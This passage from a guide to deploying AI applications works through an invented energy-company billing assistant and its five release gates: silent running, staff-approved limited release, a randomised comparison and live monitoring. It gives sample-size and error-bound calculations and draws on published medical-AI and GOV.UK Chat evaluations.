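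Someone also needs the authority to act. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding a single result, suspending a device across a whole unit and deciding that it is safe to restart, and recommends that a hospital assign each decision to someone and test the arrangement with drills. The person who decides about the label shouldn't gain from keeping it. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. The head of complaints, who has little to lose from withdrawing the label, is a better choice than the manager who promised the board savings from the assistant. The association could let any repairs officer suspend unread answers but require the head of complaints to approve a restart, since a needless suspension usually means a few hours' extra work and a premature restart could hurt someone.

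### Does easy withdrawal encourage early release?

A team that can withdraw the label within an hour may be less careful about awarding it. Managers can say that monitoring will catch any problem, and users then do the testing that the team skipped. The recall figures give this objection some support. Many recalls came soon after clearance, and publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason, though they didn't test this. Neither study shows that the prospect of an easy recall led anyone to release a device early.

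Making withdrawal difficult would probably cause more harm. If withdrawal is slow and embarrassing, staff will hesitate to report problems and managers will explain them away, so a failing application will stay in use for longer. It is better to keep the decisions to grant and withdraw the label separate. The association should require the same evidence for the label however quickly it could withdraw it, and should never count a plan for withdrawal as part of that evidence. An application that loses the label should need new evidence to regain it, which gives the team a reason not to apply too soon. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach for regulators, in which clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

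This reply is strongest where the operator can undo the harm. When the insurer's error rate doubles, the chart takes a little over two weeks on average to catch it, and the clerks' sample from that period will contain about 18 more misrouted claims than usual. The insurer can still send those claims, and others like them, to the right department. The association has no comparable remedy for a tenant who was told to ignore a smell of gas. Someone may die before monitoring detects a failure of that kind, so the association needs strong evidence and other safeguards before release.

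## A worked decision, from pilot to stable status

In this invented example, an energy company wants an AI assistant to answer household customers' written questions about their bills. It has 1,000 of these conversations a day, more in a week than the housing association has in a year. Its staff settle about 80 per cent of them without the customer having to come back, and its board will accept at most one serious error in 1,000 conversations. The figures and pass marks are also invented, but the order of the steps follows published practice.

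*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes four phases for AI in hospitals: testing each component, running the system silently, evaluating it in live use with clinicians in charge, and monitoring it. Before each move to the next phase, the hospital sets acceptance criteria, names the people responsible and prepares a way to roll back. The proposal is a design, with no results from a working hospital. The energy company uses five gates because it also wants a randomised comparison with its existing service and a period of observation before it calls the application stable.

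| Gate | Entry condition | Evidence | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Staff can take over all conversations | Five-part claim, pinned snapshot, regression test run twice | Every part is specific enough to prove wrong, and the test gives steady scores | Head of complaints |
| 2. Silent running | Gate 1 passed | 3,000 reviewed conversations | No serious error | Head of complaints |
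| 3. Limited release | Gate 2 passed, attack tests done, staff trained | 5,400 conversations in which staff approve each answer | At most one serious error in the drafts, and staff catch all 30 planted errors | Head of complaints and billing manager |
| 4. Randomised comparison | Gate 3 passed, version frozen, analysis fixed | About 3,740 conversations in each group | Resolution less than 3 points below that of staff, and fewer than eight serious errors | Head of complaints, advised by an outside analyst |
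| 5. General release | Gate 4 passed | 90 days of use, with 100 conversations reviewed a day | At most three serious errors in 9,000 | The board |

### Gate 1: the claim

The company pins a model snapshot and records the prompt, filters and tariff tables used with it. The context of use is written billing questions in English from household customers, and the answers are sent without human review. The company measures two outcomes. A conversation is *resolved* if the customer doesn't contact the company about the same matter again within 14 days. An error is *serious* if it could cost the customer more than £50, lead to disconnection or reveal another customer's account. The claim covers routine updates to the tariff tables, but not a new model, tool or language.

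At 1,000 conversations a day, a limit of one serious error in 1,000 allows one every day, or 365 a year. The board should see that number before it agrees to the limit. It may decide that some mistakes are too dangerous to accept even at that rate. For example, ordinary code could send every message that mentions medical equipment at home straight to a member of staff.

### Gate 2: silent running

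In *silent running*, also called shadow mode or a silent trial, an application processes live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who act on them. The company's staff answer customers as usual while the assistant drafts its own reply to each message. Reviewers later judge the drafts from 3,000 conversations, each with a different customer, taken at 100 a day for 30 days to cover a full monthly billing cycle. At five minutes per conversation, the review takes 250 hours.

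If the reviewers find no serious errors, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1 per cent, and the assistant passes. One serious error would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent and two would raise it to about 0.21 per cent, so the assistant would fail in either case. If the company repairs the assistant and tries again, it needs 3,000 new conversations. It also needs a record of every attempt, because an assistant with an error rate exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time and about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

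Silent running can expose problems that don't appear in tests on stored cases. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in silent running, when no infant's care depended on it. The developers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney, and the image format. After they addressed these, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

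*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples of such trials but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patients. The company's reviewers should therefore check each draft against the customer's account, not just judge whether it sounds right.

Silent running leaves two things untested. Like stored conversations, it can't show where the assistant's own replies would have led the customer. Customers also don't know that a chatbot is reading their messages, so they have no reason to try to trick it until it goes live. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 such attempts among about 26,500 questions to the British government's chatbot. The chatbot's safeguards stopped all of them. The energy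 company should therefore pay people to attack its assistant before Gate 3.

### Gate 3: limited release with staff approval

The assistant now drafts replies to 300 conversations a day, and a member of staff approves or corrects each one before the customer sees it. DECIDE-AI covers this stage for medical AI. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed the checklist with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Its 27 items cover what researchers should report when medical AI is first used on a small scale in live care, where its advice can affect patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter, also applies DECIDE-AI to the move out of shadow mode, but the guideline itself defines live evaluation in contrast to shadow mode.

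Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to phase 1 and 2 drug trials. They treat the clinicians who use the system as study participants, because their experience and training affect the results. A comparison group is optional, since early studies are usually too small to show which method works better. Developers may keep improving the system if they do so safely and report the changes, whereas changes during a later comparative trial would make the results hard to interpret. The checklist covers only what to report, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following it doesn't make a study sound.

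The company can accordingly spend the first two weeks of Gate 3 improving the prompt. It then freezes the version and counts serious errors in the next 5,400 drafts, which takes 18 days. Because busy staff will miss some errors, a supervisor slips 30 wrong drafts into the queue and stops any that they approve. If staff catch all 30, they probably catch at least 90 per cent of errors like these. One serious error in 5,400 drafts then gives an upper bound of

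4.74 / (5,400 × 0.9) ≈ 0.098%,

which is just inside the limit.

The company also learns whether staff use the drafts at all. Low use was a problem for Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, with AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda audited 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. That was reassuring, though it only rules out a rate of unsafe advice above about 3 per cent. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background and interrupt only when it found a serious problem.

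### Gate 4: a randomised comparison

Until now, staff have read the assistant's answers before they went to customers. The company wants to send answers without this review, so it has to test them that way. It randomly assigns each customer to either the assistant or staff, and keeps them in the same group if they write again. The staff in the comparison should not have worked with the assistant's drafts in Gate 3.

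The company will accept a resolution rate up to 3 percentage points below that of its staff. If both groups really resolve 80 per cent of conversations, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 3,740.

The 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5 per cent level, so an assistant that is 3 points worse than the staff has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The 1.28 corresponds to 90 per cent power, so an assistant that is as good as the staff has a 90 per cent chance of passing.

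Suppose staff resolve 80.0 per cent and the assistant 79.2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 1.0 point better to 2.6 points worse, so the assistant passes. At 78.5 per cent it would fail, because the interval would extend to 3.3 points worse. An assistant that is truly 1 point worse is well within the margin, but it has only about a 57 per cent chance of passing a trial of this size. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take about 8,500 conversations per group.

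With 1,000 conversations a day, 3,740 per group would take less than eight days, but the company should spread them over four weeks to cover the whole billing cycle. The assistant then handles about 134 a day, few enough for two reviewers to read them all by the next working day and correct any mistakes. This review is needed because a conversation can seem resolved despite an error, since a customer who wrongly believes that a bill is settled won't write again. An assistant exactly at the limit for serious errors would make about four in 3,740 conversations, so one shouldn't end the trial. The company stops the trial at the eighth because an assistant at the limit would make that many less than 4 per cent of the time.

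The next stage of Penda's work shows why a comparison should include the outcome that matters, which here is whether patients recover. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the rebuilt AI Consult. Independent doctors found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the visits where clinicians had the tool. The share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was similar, at 3.8 per cent with the tool and 4.3 per cent without. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. According to the medical news site ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI and 2.0 per cent without, a difference that is not significant. Clinicians with the tool again made better decisions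 and kept better records, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often as a result.

### Gate 5: general release, then the label

The assistant now answers all customers, but it keeps its experimental status for another 90 days. Reviewers read 100 randomly chosen conversations a day, or 9,000 in total. The assistant passes if they find three serious errors, which put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.086 per cent, and fails if they find four, which raise it to 0.102 per cent. If the 90 days fall in summer, the stable label should not cover questions about winter heating payments until the assistant has answered them in live use.

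The British government also treated release and stable status separately. The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance, with 10,136 people on the web and then 641 in an app. Its accuracy score rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. On 26 March 2026, GDS switched the chatbot on for all users of the app without telling them. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions before the official launch on 14 May, and that performance matched the last pilot. Three months later, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental.

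The rollout was careful, but the published figures would not pass the energy company's gates. GDS reviewed 1,338 answers in the app pilot. Even if a review of that size found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.22 per cent. The 73 per cent of app users who found the chatbot useful appears to be based on 45 survey responses, so the true share could plausibly be between 60 and 86 per cent.

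The accuracy score also combines mild and serious failures. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, so many "inaccurate" answers were merely incomplete, but others can be costly. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by a British group that publishes tax guidance, reports that the chatbot told a tester that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, when it may. Accuracy on LITRG's tax questions was below 90 per cent, though the sample was much smaller. The Open Data Institute found that several chatbots were generally accurate on government questions but had a similar "long tail" of significantly wrong answers. The energy company therefore counts serious errors separately, and should also check whether they cluster in one topic, such as refunds.

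The five gates take about six and a half months, including two weeks at the end of Gate 4 to see which customers write again. If the provider retires the snapshot a year after release, the company will get less than six months of stable service from it. The company should therefore start with the newest snapshot that does well in its regression test.

### Three changes after the label

The provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model snapshot, so the company tests a new one. The old snapshot keeps its label while it is in service. In the first week, the company runs the regression test several times on both snapshots. For the next 15 days, the new snapshot runs silently while reviewers read 3,000 of its drafts, using the same pass mark as before.

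The company then randomly assigns customers to the old or new snapshot. To prevent bio-creep, it measures the 3-point margin from the staff's 80 per cent. The old snapshot was 0.8 points below staff in Gate 4, so the new one may be at most 2.2 points below the old. Testing this smaller margin requires about 7,150 conversations per group, or two weeks of all the company's traffic. This calculation treats the 0.8 as exact, although it is an estimate. With another two weeks to count returning customers, the whole process takes about 50 days, which leaves ten for repairs. The company should also time the replies, because GDS found that this year's newest models were more powerful but slower, and that its users were more satisfied when answers came faster.

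If the new snapshot passes, it replaces the old one for all customers but stays provisional until reviewers have read enough live conversations to support the limit again.

The company wants the assistant to sound more like its best staff, so it fine-tunes the model on 20,000 past conversations. Some contain old tariffs or bad advice, and all contain personal details that the model might repeat to somebody else. Before training, the company removes those details and sets aside the conversations it uses for testing, because training on them would inflate the model's score. It then compares the fine-tuned model with the original and with one trained only on checked transcripts, and tries to extract other customers' data.

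After that, the fine-tuned model goes through the same silent running and randomised comparison as a new snapshot. The original keeps answering customers and keeps its label. Since nobody is retiring the original, the company has no deadline and can abandon the fine-tune if the gain is small. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes its sensible rule for this. Each new version should improve at least one of six qualities, such as factual accuracy or completeness, without making any of the others worse.

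About 50 customers a day write in Polish, and Polish-speaking staff answer them. When the company extends the assistant to these customers, it starts as experimental for them. The English service stays stable if the regression test shows that adding Polish hasn't changed the English answers. The company can still use its evidence that the assistant looks up accounts correctly, but it doesn't know whether the assistant can understand a complaint or explain a tariff clearly in Polish.

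Polish therefore goes through all the gates, with reviewers who read the language. At 50 conversations a day, silent running takes 60 days and the randomised comparison about 150. A 5-point margin would cut the comparison to 54 days, but it would mean accepting worse service for Polish speakers because there are fewer of them. The company would do better to keep staff approving the Polish answers for longer, which is practical because those answers make up only a twentieth of the total.

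### Lower and higher stakes

Suppose the same company gives its staff a writing aid that suggests wording for internal newsletters. The writer reads every suggestion, and a bad one wastes a minute. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends the same sequence of gates for clinical, research, teaching and business tools, but varies what counts as failure and who decides. The full sequence is more than the writing aid's risk justifies. Silent running would add little because the writer can reject a poor suggestion, and a randomised trial would cost more than any likely mistake. The company could skip Gates 2 to 4 and even use a model alias. It should still write a short claim, read perhaps 50 finished newsletters for errors that writers missed, and give staff a way to report problems. If someone starts using the tool for letters to customers, the context of use has changed and the skipped gates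 apply.

A tool that decides how urgently patients need a doctor would need much more. A September 2026 review of AI for choosing heart medicines, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, puts validation on patients from other places and periods before silent running, and a randomised trial after early clinical use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds an ethics review even for the silent stage, a ruling on whether the tool is legally a medical device, checks for bias between patient groups, and stress tests with unusual cases. The SPIRIT-AI guideline covers the randomised trial's protocol, and CONSORT-AI covers its report.

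The amount of evidence needed also grows. Suppose the hospital tolerates one miss in 1,000 emergencies, and one patient in 50 is an emergency. A record of 3,000 patients would include only about 60 emergencies, so even if the tool missed none, the upper bound on the share missed would be 5 per cent. To lower that bound to 0.1 per cent, the hospital would need 3,000 emergencies without a miss, which would take about 150,000 patients. It would also have to find out what happened to the patients the tool sent home, because any missed emergencies would be among them.

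A 3-point margin would be indefensible for a trial of harm to patients. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for about 2 per cent of patients, so the margin would let failures rise to 5 per cent. With a margin of half a point, the formula from Gate 4 gives about 16,500 patients per group, more than three times as many as in Kenya. If the hospital randomised by clinician, with about 94 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of patients who share one, it would need nearly 32,000 per group. Few hospitals could run a trial this large alone, so most would need to join with others or keep a clinician checking every decision.
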